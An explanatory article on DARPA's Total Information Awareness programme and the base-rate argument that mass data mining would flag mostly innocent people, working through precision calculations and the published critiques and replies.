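# False positives, base rates and the case against Total Information Awareness data mining

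## What did Total Information Awareness propose, and why does the rarity of terrorists matter?

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a research programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative technology for the US military. It became public in 2002 and lost its funding in 2003. Its researchers wanted to know whether computers could find signs of terrorist planning in very large stores of records, such as travel bookings, payments, phone calls and intelligence reports. The public debate over TIA was mostly about privacy. Some computer scientists and security writers argued more narrowly that terrorists are so rare that even a very accurate search would mostly pick out innocent people. They also argued that attacks are so few that a computer has little to learn from.

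### A short history

DARPA opened its Information Awareness Office in January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks. It put John Poindexter in charge, a retired admiral who had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser. The office took over several existing DARPA projects and started new ones, ranging from machine translation to face recognition. TIA itself was the project that would combine the others into a prototype for intelligence analysts, with a full version due in fiscal year 2007. Its own budget was a modest $54 million or so for 2003 to 2005, according to DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, includes the related projects in its *Review of May 20 Report on Total Information Awareness* (2003) and puts the total at about $140 million for 2003 alone.

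Few people had heard of TIA before the Washington Post and the New York Times reported on it in early November 2002. According to the Washington Examiner's *Total Misrepresentation*, an opinion piece defending the programme, there was little objection until 14 November, when the Times columnist William Safire published "You Are a Suspect" and warned of a government dossier on every American. Early in 2003 Congress passed a measure that barred the use of TIA against Americans and stopped further work unless DARPA submitted a report explaining the programme within 90 days. DARPA delivered the report on 20 May and renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness, saying that the old name had made some people think of dossiers on citizens. Congress still removed the funding and closed the office in September 2003, though a classified annex to the spending law let other agencies continue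 some of the components for foreign intelligence.

Most accounts give privacy as the reason, and the evidence largely supports them. ASIS International's *Digging Deeper into Data Mining* (2004) quotes a Pentagon advisory committee that reviewed the affair that year. The committee blamed TIA's "perceived insensitivity to critical privacy issues" and the way DARPA had presented the programme. It still called data mining "a vital tool in the fight against terrorism", so it probably did not think the idea was unworkable.

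Doubts about whether TIA would work existed from the start. In December 2002 Salon (2002) described data-mining specialists as "guardedly hopeful" about such a system, but already worried about false positives, among other things. The ACLU (2003) noted that Congress had asked DARPA to assess TIA's "likely efficacy" as well as its effect on privacy, and the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* (2003) lists technical feasibility among the questions legislators might consider. But the best-known technical critiques, Schneier's *Data Mining for Terrorists* (2006) and Harper and Jonas's *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), came out more than two years after the programme closed.

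### What DARPA said about patterns

It is hard to pin down how TIA would have found a plot. In the main account in DARPA's report, a "red team" of experienced analysts would invent attacks on the United States, work out what preparation each would take, and list the transactions that the preparation would leave behind, such as air tickets for scouting a target, fees for specialised training and purchases of bomb materials. Other analysts would then search whatever databases the law allowed for those combinations of transactions. DARPA insisted that this was "not a matter of looking for unusual patterns", since the red team would already have predicted the patterns.

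Elsewhere in the same document, the plan looks more like discovery. The "pattern learning" strand of one component project, Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery (EELD), aimed in part to suggest "previously unknown but potentially significant patterns". DARPA also meant to train software to recognise the relationships typical of terrorist groups. It conceded that the work is much easier with a suspect to start from, but it expected more "sleeper" cells with no known tie to any known terrorist and wanted techniques that would find those too. DARPA also acknowledged that while commercial data mining looks for habits that many customers share, the patterns that interest an intelligence agency are "extremely rare".

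Critics found the plan unclear, with some justification. EFF complained of "broad and vague generalities" and could not tell how anyone would judge whether TIA was effective. The 2004 advisory committee faulted "the lack of clarity and consistency" in how DARPA had described the programme. DARPA guessed that its early presentations had left people unable to separate long-range visions from research directions and from experiments already under way. The vagueness matters to the technical argument because the two versions of the plan have different weaknesses. Software that learns patterns needs past attacks to learn from, while a red team can work without them but has to guess right. Either version will produce false alarms when analysts run it on ordinary people's records.

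DARPA's report discusses false alarms candidly but briefly. It called them part of "a very difficult problem", said that tests had only just begun, and gave no results. The tests used an artificial world of about ten million imaginary people who phoned each other, travelled and shopped. Researchers added some odd but innocent behaviour, and a red team hid simulated plots among the billions of transactions. DARPA wrote that there was "no reason to proceed" if the software could not pick out the plots even in this artificial world. One of TIA's stated goals was to develop a set of patterns covering at least 90 percent of known past foreign terrorist attacks, but the list of goals included no limit on the number of innocent people those patterns might also fit.

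### Two kinds of search, two kinds of error

Subject-based data mining starts from a known suspect and traces links to other people, places and accounts. Pattern-based data mining searches records for anyone who fits a statistical pattern, without starting from a suspect. TIA was to do both, and DARPA spoke of turning attack scenarios into "subject-and pattern-based queries". The false-positive objection concerns pattern-based searches, where everybody in the database is a candidate.

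Such a search can go wrong by flagging an innocent person, which is a false positive, or by missing a real terrorist, which is a false negative. Four quantities are needed to see how often each happens and what a flag is worth:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the population that truly belongs to the group sought, before any test.
- The sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real targets that the system flags.
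- The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of all innocents that the system flags.
- The precision is the share of flagged people who are real targets.

An investigator with a list of flagged names cares about precision, the share of those names that belong to terrorists, which is easy to confuse with the other rates. A false positive rate of 1 percent means that 1 percent of all the innocent people in the country are on the list, not that 1 percent of the names on the list are innocent.

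The formula follows from counting heads. In a population of *N* people there are *pN* targets, and the system flags *spN* of them. There are (1 − *p*)*N* innocents, and it flags *f*(1 − *p*)*N* of those. Precision is the first group of flagged people divided by both groups together, and *N* cancels:

precision = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is very small, the term for innocent people in the denominator is much larger than the other term unless *f* is also very small. The base rate fallacy is judging a flag by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the target is.

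### The numbers for terrorism

A *Scientific American* editorial of March 2003 supposed that there were 1,000 terrorists in the United States and that a search had a 99 percent success rate, and concluded that "the vast majority of red flags will be red herrings". *Information Awareness*, a conference paper by Jensen, Rattigan and Blau from the same year, quotes the passage but uses a simulation to argue that the critics' picture of such systems is too simple. EELD partly funded the research.

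If 1,000 people in a population of about 280 million are terrorists, the base rate is 1 in 280,000. With a sensitivity of 99 percent, the system finds 990 of the terrorists and misses 10. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, it also flags 2.8 million innocent people. Precision is then 990 divided by roughly 2,801,000, so about 1 flag in 2,800 is right. A flagged person is about 99 times as likely as the average resident to be a terrorist, but is still almost certainly innocent.

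The search would remain imprecise even if most of the editorial's inputs changed considerably. Raising the sensitivity from 99 to 100 percent would catch the last ten terrorists but barely change the precision. The figure of 1,000 terrorists is only an assumption, but even a much larger figure would not raise the precision enough. Jensen and colleagues remark that even extremely high estimates put potential terrorists at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the population. That would be up to 28,000 people, and at that base rate, about one in a hundred people flagged by the same search would be a potential terrorist.

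The false positive rate matters most. Setting precision to one half and solving the formula for this rate gives *f* = *sp*/(1 − *p*), or about 3.5 in a million here. For half of the people it flags to be terrorists, the system could wrongly flag only 990 people in the whole country. That rate is about 2,800 times lower than the 1 percent the editorial had already called amazing.

| Terrorists among 280 million people | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Terrorists found | Innocents flagged | Flags that are right |
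|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 990 | 2.8 million | 1 in 2,800 |
| 28,000 | 99% | 1% | 27,720 | 2.8 million | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 999 | 280,000 | 1 in 280 |
| 1,000 | 99% | about 3.5 in a million | 990 | about 990 | 1 in 2 |

A single accuracy figure hides all of this. A program that flagged nobody would be useless, yet it would classify more than 99.999 percent of Americans correctly.

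The same formula explains why the objection largely doesn't apply to subject-based searches. Suppose investigators look only at the close contacts of a known terrorist, and that 1 in 100 of those contacts is involved in the plot. With the same 99 percent sensitivity and 1 percent false positive rate, half the people flagged by the editorial's search would now be involved. The search is more accurate because the investigators used an existing lead to start from a group in which plotters are less rare.

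DARPA's artificial world was large enough to test for the required false positive rate. Among ten million imaginary people, 3.5 in a million comes to about 35 false alarms, and the researchers could count them because they knew who the plotters were. But invented people may not have as many innocent oddities as real people do, so a false positive rate measured on them might not hold for a real population.

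### The computer scientists' letter

The argument had reached the Senate two months before the editorial, in USACM's *Letter from ACM Senate Committee on Armed Services Leaders* (2003). USACM was the US public policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society with more than 70,000 members. USACM's co-chairs, Barbara Simons and Eugene Spafford, wrote to the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee on 23 January. They welcomed research on data mining, but doubted that TIA could prevent terrorism and asked for an independent review that included its technical feasibility. Much of the letter concerns security, privacy and the cost to electronic commerce, and the false-positive argument takes up two short paragraphs.

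In its letter, USACM assumed for illustration that the system was 99.9 percent accurate, a level it thought nobody could reach in practice, and that the government checked everyone's records once a month. As many as 3 million citizens a year could then come under false suspicion. One wrong flag per thousand people would produce about 280,000 wrong flags a month, or a little over 3 million a year. USACM also predicted that real terrorists would go to great lengths to make their behaviour statistically normal. If they succeeded, the system's sensitivity would fall as well, and it would correctly flag even fewer terrorists.

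Jensen and colleagues pointed out in a footnote that the annual total assumes each month's errors are largely independent, so that every run flags a mostly new set of innocent people. That is unlikely, because the records of someone who flies often and buys chemicals for a living will look much the same in February as in January. If the same people keep being flagged, the number wrongly flagged in a year stays much closer to the monthly 280,000. Jensen and colleagues estimated that the annual total may be exaggerated by as much as tenfold.

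The correction is sound but less reassuring than it seems. If the errors were independent, investigators could easily solve the problem by acting only on people flagged two months in a row. At one error per thousand, only about 280 innocent people in the country would be flagged twice by chance, along with nearly all the terrorists. Because errors persist, repeating the test on the same habits clears few of the innocent people it flagged, and they remain under suspicion month after month. The correction also doesn't change the result of any single run. With the editorial's 1,000 terrorists, a month's list would still contain some 281,000 names, of which 999 would be terrorists.

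## Why did Schneier, Jonas and Harper say that data mining would not find terrorists?

In February 2006, the National Journal reported that some of TIA's research had moved to a group linked to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who writes about security, published his essay against data mining in March. Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a paper in December that mentions the National Journal report.

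### Schneier's three conditions

Schneier accepted that data mining works for some purposes. He wrote that it works best with a well-defined profile to search for, a reasonable number of cases each year and false alarms that do little harm. Credit card fraud meets all three conditions. Thieves fit a profile because they tend to buy luxuries and goods they can easily resell. They misuse about 10 million of the 900 million cards in the United States each year, so card companies have plenty of examples. When the software is wrong, the company phones the cardholder, which takes a few minutes.

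Schneier thought that terrorist plots meet none of the conditions under which data mining works well. Plots share some warning signs, but each plot is different, and Schneier (2007) added in *How to Not Catch Terrorists* that innocent events show the same signs. Plots are also very rare, and a false alarm sends FBI agents after an innocent person.

Schneier illustrated the effect of rarity with an imagined system that examines a trillion events a year, or about ten emails, calls, purchases and web visits per American per day. Ten of the trillion events are real plots. The system misses one plot in a thousand and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. It would raise a billion false alarms for every real plot, and the police would have to investigate 27 million alarms a day. A false positive rate of one in a million would still leave about 2,750 a day, and Schneier expected that lowering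 the rate that far would make the system miss some of the ten plots.

These totals are so large because Schneier counted events rather than people. A trillion events a year is more than 3,000 for each American, so the average person would set off the alarm about 33 times a year. Police would not open 33 inquiries into one person, and a sensible program would not judge each phone call on its own. DARPA had planned to look for combinations of transactions. If the system judged each person once, with the same 1 percent false positive rate, it would flag about 3 million people. In his 2007 essay, Schneier replaced the trillion events with a billion possible plots, one of them real, which reduced the false alarms to 10 million a year. That is about 27,000 a day, though the essay gives 270,000.

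A reader of Schneier's blog called the credit card comparison "a bit rigged" because it compared a number of cards with a number of events. The contrast is still large when the units match. If a card company ran a test with Schneier's error rates once on each of the 900 million cards, it would find nearly all of the 10 million stolen ones and wrongly flag 8.9 million others, so slightly more than half of its flags would be right. In the *Scientific American* editorial's hypothetical search for terrorists, with much the same error rates, only about one flag in 2,800 would be right.

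### Would a precision of 23 percent be useless?

Floyd Rudmin, a psychology professor in Norway, counted people in his calculation in *The Politics of Paranoia and Intimidation* (May 2006). Schneier reposted the calculation that July in *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* as a more formal version of his own argument.

Rudmin assumed that 1,000 of 300 million Americans were terrorists and calculated the probability that a person flagged by the NSA's monitoring of calls and emails would be one of them. If the NSA identified 40 percent of the terrorists and wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag 400 terrorists and 30,000 innocent people, so the probability would be 1.3 percent. Identifying 70 percent of the terrorists would raise it to 2.3 percent. In the best case, the NSA would identify 90 percent and wrongly flag only one innocent person in 100,000.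 It would then flag 900 terrorists and 3,000 innocent people, and the probability would be 23 percent. Rudmin called even this useless because it is "well below flipping a coin".

The comparison with a coin is a mistake, as several of Schneier's readers pointed out. Flipping a coin for every American would select 150 million people, and terrorists would be as rare among them as in the whole population. They would be about 69,000 times more common on a list where nearly one name in four belongs to a terrorist. One reader thought that even a precision of 1 percent would be "rather useful", because the NSA would have to look at only 100 people to find one terrorist. Another noted that precision alone doesn't determine whether a program is worthwhile. That also depends on how the harm of missing a terrorist compares with the harm of suspecting an innocent person.

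The readers were right, and Rudmin's conclusion that mass surveillance "cannot work" does not follow from his numbers. But his best case assumes a false positive rate a thousand times lower than Schneier's, and neither he nor the readers gave evidence that any system could achieve that rate.

Rudmin also showed that common targets are much easier to find. If 30 percent of Americans wanted President Bush impeached, as a poll had suggested, a system that identified 90 percent of them with a 1 percent false positive rate would be right about 98 percent of the people it flagged. He took this as a hint that the NSA was really after political opponents, but the arithmetic shows only that such a search would be feasible.

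### The leads before September 11

Harper and Jonas started with a case where they thought ordinary detective work could have succeeded. In January 2000, intelligence officers watched a terrorist meeting in Kuala Lumpur attended by Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, who later helped hijack American Airlines flight 77. The CIA learned in March that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but did not tell the FBI. An FBI analyst did not grasp what the two men's visits to the United States might mean until August 2001. The FBI then gave the search for al-Mihdhar to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days to open a case. Al-Hazmi's name and address were in the San Diego phone book.

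Investigators could have followed links from those two men to other hijackers. One had applied for a Florida identity card with an address that al-Hazmi also used. Al-Hazmi and his fellow hijacker Salem al-Hazmi booked their tickets with the same Visa card, and Abdulaziz al-Omari booked his with Mohamed Atta's frequent flyer number. Harper and Jonas admitted that it was "Monday morning quarterbacking" to suggest that the FBI could have caught all 19. They relied on a more modest finding by the official 9/11 Commission that detaining the right few might have derailed the plot.

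The 9/11 case is good evidence that the government neglected subject-based work, because it had the names of two hijackers before the attack. It is weaker evidence that subject-based work is enough, because people who already knew all 19 names traced most of the links. DARPA was worried about sleeper cells with no known suspect to start from, and the method Harper and Jonas recommend cannot find such a cell until a lead turns up.

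### Too few attacks to learn from

Harper and Jonas then explained why pattern-based searches work in business but would not find terrorists. A retailer can study thousands of existing customers, build a profile and send advertisements to strangers who fit it. More than 90 percent of them will not respond, but each wasted advertisement costs only about a dollar. Software that looks for card fraud learns from many thousands of known frauds a year. Terrorists, by contrast, carry out one or two major attacks every few years and plan each one differently. Harper and Jonas concluded that there are "no meaningful patterns" for a program to learn.

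That conclusion is too strong. On September 11 the airlines were using a program called CAPPS, which scored passengers to identify possible threats. According to the 9/11 Commission's *911Report Notes*, it identified 10 of the 19 hijackers, including nine of the ten on the two American Airlines flights. Hindsight cannot explain this result, because the program was in place before the attack. But the result is hard to judge without knowing how many other passengers CAPPS picked out that day, some of them at random. The hijackers it identified were still able to board.

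The lack of examples matters less for DARPA's main plan, in which a red team would invent the patterns. In *Testimony of Jim Harper*, Harper (2007) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a useful pattern must fit terrorist planning but not innocent behaviour. After September 11, officers questioned people for photographing bridges and monuments, which terrorists may do but tourists do constantly. Harper doubted that a red team could describe an attack narrowly enough to exclude innocent people and broadly enough to match a real plot. If the team did think of a workable attack, he argued, the government should protect the target directly. This is sound advice for a cockpit door, but it is harder to apply to a crowded street.

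A program with no pattern to match could still flag anything unusual. Harper and Jonas objected that everyone is unusual in some way and that terrorists could escape notice by acting normally, so a search for anomalies might do worse than picking people at random. That would be true only if terrorists looked more ordinary than the average person, and Harper and Jonas gave no evidence that they do. Their argument holds without this claim, because most unusual behaviour is innocent and, with so few attacks to study, nobody knows which kinds of unusual behaviour to look for.

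### What a false alarm costs

Harper and Jonas illustrated the base rate problem with a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A test detects the disease in 99 percent of people who have it and gives a false positive for 1 percent of those who don't, and doctors check each positive result with a biopsy. Testing 300 million people would find 297,000 of the 300,000 who are ill, but would also send almost 3 million healthy people for biopsies. Only about 9 percent of the positive results would be correct. If there are 1,000 terrorists in the country, they are 300 times rarer than people with this disease.

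The biopsy stands for the investigation that follows a flag. Harper and Jonas thought that the government did not have the resources to investigate 3 million people, and that trying to do so would take agents away from real leads. The innocent people on the list would face more and more intrusive surveillance. Harper added in his testimony that whether data mining "works" depends on what officials do with a match. A pattern that is usually wrong may be good enough for deciding where to send a police patrol, but not for tapping someone's phone. This is Schneier's third condition again, and it limits the argument, because low precision is not an objection when a false alarm has only minor consequences.

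### The Seisint list

Harper and Jonas also examined a real search by Hank Asher, who owned Seisint, a Florida company with records on some 450 million people. On the night of 13 September 2001, Asher began writing a program to score those people for signs of terrorism. In the account they took from journalist Robert O'Harrow's book *No Place to Hide*, Asher eventually produced a list of 1,200 people, five of whom were hijackers. Harper and Jonas described this as a false positive rate of more than 99 percent and called such analysis "essentially useless".

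The 99 percent figure is the share of flagged people who were innocent, 1,195 out of 1,200. The list's false positive rate was about 4 in a million, in a population of 300 million. Harper and Jonas use the term in both senses. When they discuss costs, they take a 5 percent error rate to mean that 15 million people would be investigated, 5 percent of the whole population.

Judged by the numbers alone, the list was very good. Its precision was only 0.4 percent, but just 19 people in a population of 300 million were hijackers. Lift is the precision divided by that base rate, and it measures how many times more common targets are among those flagged than in the whole population. Here it is about 66,000. The program missed 14 of the 19 hijackers, but the FBI could certainly have checked 1,200 names after an attack on that scale.

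It is not certain that this happened, though. American RadioWorks reports that Asher said five hijackers were on a list of 419 names. Shnayerson (2004), who profiled Asher for Vanity Fair, and Mother Jones' *Mining the Matrix* (2004) also report 419 names, but only one hijacker among them, along with five other people the FBI was already investigating. An Associated Press story, CBS News' *Privacy Backers Eye Matrix's Power*, describes a 2003 presentation in which Seisint said that it gave the authorities 120,000 names and that five of the 80 highest scores belonged to hijackers.

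| Account | Names | Hijackers | Precision | Lift, for 19 hijackers among 300 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harper and Jonas | 1,200 | 5 | 0.4% | 66,000 |
| American RadioWorks | 419 | 5 | 1.2% | 190,000 |
| Shnayerson; Mother Jones | 419 | 1 | 0.2% | 38,000 |
| CBS News (highest scores only) | 80 | 5 | 6.3% | 990,000 |

The lift is very large in every version, but Asher wrote the program after the attack. He probably did not copy the hijackers' names. The Justice Department released them on Friday 14 September, according to HeraldNet, and Shnayerson writes that Asher produced his list that day before they were public.

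But he knew what kind of attack it had been. He reasoned that the attackers had arrived within the last year or two, and looked for non-resident Muslims whose phone bills, utility bills and driving licences began only then. The scoring also considered pilot licences, according to CBS News. HeraldNet's *Names of 19 hijackers released* reports that by that Friday investigators believed many of the hijackers had trained as pilots. A week earlier, few people would have thought to look for pilot training. Seisint also fed in intelligence data, including addresses that other suspects had used, so the search was partly subject-based. A Florida police official later said that the state had dropped the scoring system because it was "really specific to 9/11".

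Asher's use of ethnicity and religion makes the lift look even better. Suppose a religious group makes up 1 percent of the population and all the attackers in one plot belong to it. Searching only within that group multiplies the lift by 100 without detecting any sign of planning, and the gain disappears if the next attacker is from outside the group. Such a search also places nearly all the false suspicion on one minority. Harper (2007), in *Written Questions for Jim Harper*, told senators that only a "very, very badly designed" program would use such traits, because terrorists come from many countries and religions.

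Harper and Jonas were therefore right to reject the Seisint list as evidence that data mining can find terrorists in advance, but because the list relied on hindsight, not because of the 99 percent figure. Seisint's claim that the list led to "scores" of arrests adds little evidence, since the company gave no details and immigration officers made some of the arrests.

### Taipale's replies

Kim Taipale, who directed a research centre on technology and security policy, answered Harper and Jonas at the same Senate hearing in January 2007. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) accepted that even a very accurate search for something extremely rare will produce mostly false positives, but he disputed what follows from that.

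Taipale argued that Harper and Jonas had misread the retailer's results. If 5 percent of the people who receive an advertisement respond, compared with 2.5 percent of the general population, the retailer has halved its cost per customer, even though 95 percent of the recipients ignored it. He argued that the right measure is lift, the factor by which targeting raises the success rate, and that any appreciable lift helps an agency use its analysts better. He is right that low precision, meaning that few of the people flagged are terrorists, does not show that a pattern is worthless. But precision equals lift multiplied by the base rate, so when the base rate is 1 in 300,000, a lift of 2 yields one terrorist per 150,000 names, and even a lift of 3,000 yields only one per 100. A modest lift can help officials decide whom to check first on an existing list, but it cannot justify investigating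 people who would otherwise have attracted no attention.

He argued that a program can make up for the shortage of attacks by learning from the crimes that lead up to them, such as identity theft, illegal money transfers and weapons purchases. These crimes are common enough to train a separate model for each, and a system could combine the models. He was partly right, since Harper and Jonas themselves cite card fraud as something that software can learn to detect. But few such criminals are terrorists. If each of 1,000 terrorists used one stolen card a year, they would account for only one in 10,000 of the cards that thieves misuse. A perfect fraud detector would lead police to real criminals, but it would not identify which ones were planning an attack.

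Combining several kinds of crime might narrow the list, but only if somebody knows which combinations point to a plot. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Defense Department, later concluded that nobody can validate a predictive model of rare events that have not occurred (quoted by the Cato Institute). Some plotters also commit few of the expected crimes beforehand. Al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar used their real names for their driving licences and bank accounts, so a search for identity thieves might well have missed them.

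Taipale's strongest arguments were about definitions. He called subject-based and pattern-based searches two ends of a spectrum. To find travellers who share a frequent flyer number with a suspect, for example, a computer may first have to search everyone's accounts for shared numbers. He also quoted a blog post in which Jonas said data mining could be "quite useful" for deciding which of the hundreds of thousands of people with expired visas to investigate first. So Jonas accepted some pattern-based data mining against terrorism, at least where the government already had a list of people to look into.

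The arithmetic applies to any search, whatever it is called, so the blurred line does not weaken it. Harper replied that if a pattern-based search works only with added links to known suspects, the links are probably the reason it works. He had told the committee that he knew of no comprehensive scientific study of whether data mining prevents terrorism, and thought its supporters had to prove that it could. Taipale thought it unreasonable to demand such proof before the research was done, and expected screening people in several stages to remove many false positives.

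## Can better system design escape the false-positive problem?

Data-mining researchers answered the false-positive argument long before Schneier, Jonas and Harper published their versions of it. In December 2002, about a month after the first press reports on TIA, Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro, who runs the data-mining newsletter KDnuggets, replied to a critic on a politics mailing list. In *Data miner replies to Politech, says TIA can ID terrorists* (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2002), he imagined a thousand coins, two of which are crooked and land heads only a quarter of the time. One flip of each coin can't identify the crooked ones. After 20 flips the crooked coins look suspicious, but so do a few dozen honest ones. After 1,000 flips the crooked coins have about 250 heads and the honest ones about 500, so they are easy to tell apart.

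This works for coins because each flip is new evidence, but people's records, like those in USACM's monthly checks, are largely the same from one check to the next. Piatetsky-Shapiro conceded that no system could find one terrorist who does one slightly suspicious thing, but he expected a system to find many terrorists who do many strongly suspicious things. He thought TIA's research should determine how many it would take.

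In July 2003 Piatetsky-Shapiro (2003) announced an open letter titled *"Data Mining" Is NOT Against Civil Liberties*. It came from the executive committee of SIGKDD, the data-mining group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The ACM's policy committee had warned the Senate about TIA in January. SIGKDD was responding to bad press and to bills in Congress, one of which would have suspended data mining without defining it. Taipale (2003), in *Data Mining and Domestic Security*, quotes SIGKDD's view that the bills "do not reflect a sound understanding of data mining science, technology or applications". That may well have been true of the bills, but it does not address how many false positives a low base rate produces.

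### A simulation with connected people

Jensen and colleagues tried to answer the false-positive objection by arguing that critics naively pictured software that judges each person once, in isolation, with a yes or no. They said a real system could use the calls, payments and shared addresses that connect people. It could also score everyone, so officials could adjust the cut-off depending on which kind of error they feared more, and run repeatedly, using early results to improve later ones. Jensen knew the problem well. In an earlier study for Congress on screening wire transfers for money laundering, he and his co-authors had warned that about 99 percent of the flagged transfers would be legitimate.

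The simulation had 5,000 imaginary people in 1,000 groups of five, the size of most of the September 11 hijacking teams. Each group had a 2 percent chance of being a terrorist cell, so a typical run contained about 100 terrorists. Each person had four outgoing links, on average two of them to people in the same group. The software had data on the links but not on the groups.

In the first pass, each person received a random score from a bell curve. The terrorists' curve was centred 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else's, so terrorists usually scored higher, but the two curves overlapped a lot. In the second pass, the software replaced each score with the average of that person's score and the scores of everyone linked to them. This tended to cancel out chance errors, because an innocent person with a high score mostly had low-scoring contacts, while a terrorist with a low score had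 some high-scoring accomplices.

Jensen and colleagues found that the second pass beat the first at every cut-off. A rough calculation from their settings indicates that, if the cut-off is low enough to catch half the terrorists, the first pass flags about 7 percent of innocent people and the second about 3 percent. Since one person in 50 in the simulation is a terrorist, precision rises from about 13 percent to about 25 percent.

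Terrorists are far rarer in the real population. Even at 1 in 10,000, the researchers' upper limit, only one in 600 people flagged by the same second pass would be a terrorist. With the *Scientific American* editorial's 1,000 terrorists, it would be one in 17,000. Better first-pass scores or tighter groups would improve these figures, as the researchers showed by varying both. But averaging over links cuts the false positives by a little more than half here, and a search of the whole country needs to cut them by a factor of thousands.

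A second experiment tested whether the system could work with less data. The software scored everyone on basic facts, then collected the links of only the top-scoring 2 percent, and then the links of their contacts. Accuracy fell, but the software needed the complete records of only about 10 percent of the people, which in the United States would still be about 28 million.

This experiment also shows why links help find people the first pass missed. By a similar calculation, only about a quarter of the simulated terrorists score in the top 2 percent, but about three in four cells have at least one member who does, and that member's links can lead to the others.

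Jensen and colleagues, whose funding came partly from DARPA, described their analysis as "neither a defense nor a critique of any particular system concept" and said they did not intend it to prove that such a system could work. They also set out four conditions that a real system would have to meet, which are at least as informative as the simulation.

For averaging to work, terrorists must operate in groups and be linked mainly to other terrorists. It gives almost no help against someone who plots alone. The links must also be hard to avoid or fake, because plotters who know about the system could stop phoning each other, use false identities or contact strangers to create noise. Taipale answered a similar objection by arguing that evasion can itself be visible. British forces who set up a roadblock in IRA areas would often watch the side roads for drivers trying to avoid it. This tactic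 is reasonable at a roadblock, where few people have a reason to turn off, but less promising in phone records, where a great many innocent people make few calls.

The remaining assumption is that the first pass does not make the same mistake about everyone in a group. Jensen and colleagues thought this was "almost certainly false for many specific cases". Suppose five members of a family send money to relatives in a war zone. Each gets a high score for the same innocent reason, so averaging their scores does not correct the mistake.

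### Screening in stages

Taipale relied more on a different design, in which only the people flagged by one test go on to the next. He gave the Senate an example with 300 million people, 3,000 of them terrorists, and a test that is 99.9 percent accurate for both terrorists and innocent people. The test flags 2,997 terrorists and 299,997 innocent people, so only about 1 percent of the flags are right. Taipale called it naive to end the analysis there, because a real system would examine the flagged people again before anything happened to them.

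If the second test is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors, it leaves about 300 innocent people still flagged, and precision rises to 91 percent. Precision is so much higher after the second test because terrorists make up 1 in 100 of the people tested, instead of 1 in 100,000. But if the two tests often make errors for the same reasons, and the second clears only 90 percent of the innocent people, about 30,000 remain flagged and precision is only 9 percent.

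| People still under suspicion | Terrorists | Innocents | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 3,000 | 299,997,000 | 0.001% |
| After the first test | 2,997 | 299,997 | 1% |
| After an independent second test | 2,994 | 300 | 91% |
| After a second test that clears only 90% of innocents | 2,994 | 30,000 | 9% |

Nine percent would be a poor basis for 33,000 wiretaps, but it might be good enough for some other purposes. Taipale pointed to a 1971 case in which a federal court thought it constitutional to search airline passengers who fit a hijacker profile, though only 6 percent of those searched were armed.

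USACM had doubted that anyone could build even one test with 99.9 percent accuracy. Weaker tests can also work if there are enough of them. The odds that a person is a terrorist are the number of terrorists divided by the number of innocents in the group. Each test that flags the person multiplies those odds by its sensitivity divided by its false positive rate, *s*/*f*, if its errors are independent of those of the earlier tests. A test that flags 90 percent of terrorists and 9 percent of innocents multiplies the odds by 10. Five such tests multiply them by 100,000, so in Taipale's population, where the odds start at 1 in 100,000, a person flagged by all five has even odds of being a terrorist.

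Misses accumulate, however. Each test misses a tenth of the terrorists who reach it, so after five tests 1,771 are left and 1,229 have escaped. Taipale's answer was to follow links back from the terrorists whom the later stages identify. If the plotters work in cells of five and the misses are independent, about 99 percent of the cells will still have at least one member on the final list. Investigators who confirm that person's role can then look for the rest of the cell with the subject-based methods that Harper and Jonas recommended. Taipale wrote that real systems would combine the two approaches. This seems to be the most promising version of the idea, although it cannot recover a lone plotter whom the tests miss.

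Taipale relied largely on Senator's *Multi-Stage Classification* (2005), which analyses how to build a series of increasingly accurate and expensive tests for both unconnected and linked records. In Taipale's summary, the best design started with a group at higher than average risk, tested it in two stages and then searched for linked groups. It produced far fewer false positives and "virtually no false negatives". But this result came from a model, and Taipale told the senators that only research on real detection systems could show whether the loss of privacy and the cost of screening would be acceptable.

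Several independent tests for terrorism may be very hard to find. An aid worker may fly to a war zone, send money there and receive calls from there. Separate tests of travel, payments and phone records would all flag that person for the same innocent reason. Software that treated the results as independent would greatly overestimate the probability that the aid worker is a terrorist.

### Human review and missing labels

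John Poindexter, who had run DARPA's Information Awareness Office, and his former deputy Robert Popp defended their approach in *Countering Terrorism through Information and Privacy Protection Technologies* (2006). They called false positives "a legitimate concern" and proposed to deal with them through repeated searches and human judgment. Analysts would see anonymous records at first and refine their searches in stages. They could act on the results only after an outside legal authority found probable cause. Popp and Poindexter compared this to hunting submarines, where analysts also remove false alarms in stages.

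These safeguards would make false positives less harmful, which partly answers Schneier's complaint about their consequences. But false positives would be just as common, and people would still have to review them. Spending one hour on each person flagged by Taipale's first test would take an analyst about 150 working years.

The comparison with submarines overlooks a navy's ability to test its sonar by sending its own submarines past it and counting how many the operators miss. In *Multi-Stage Classifier Design*, Trapeznikov and colleagues (2013) tested staged software on medical and explosives-detection data, where researchers can also establish the right answers. They cut costs substantially with little loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that screening in stages can work, at least where researchers have reliable examples to train and test it on.

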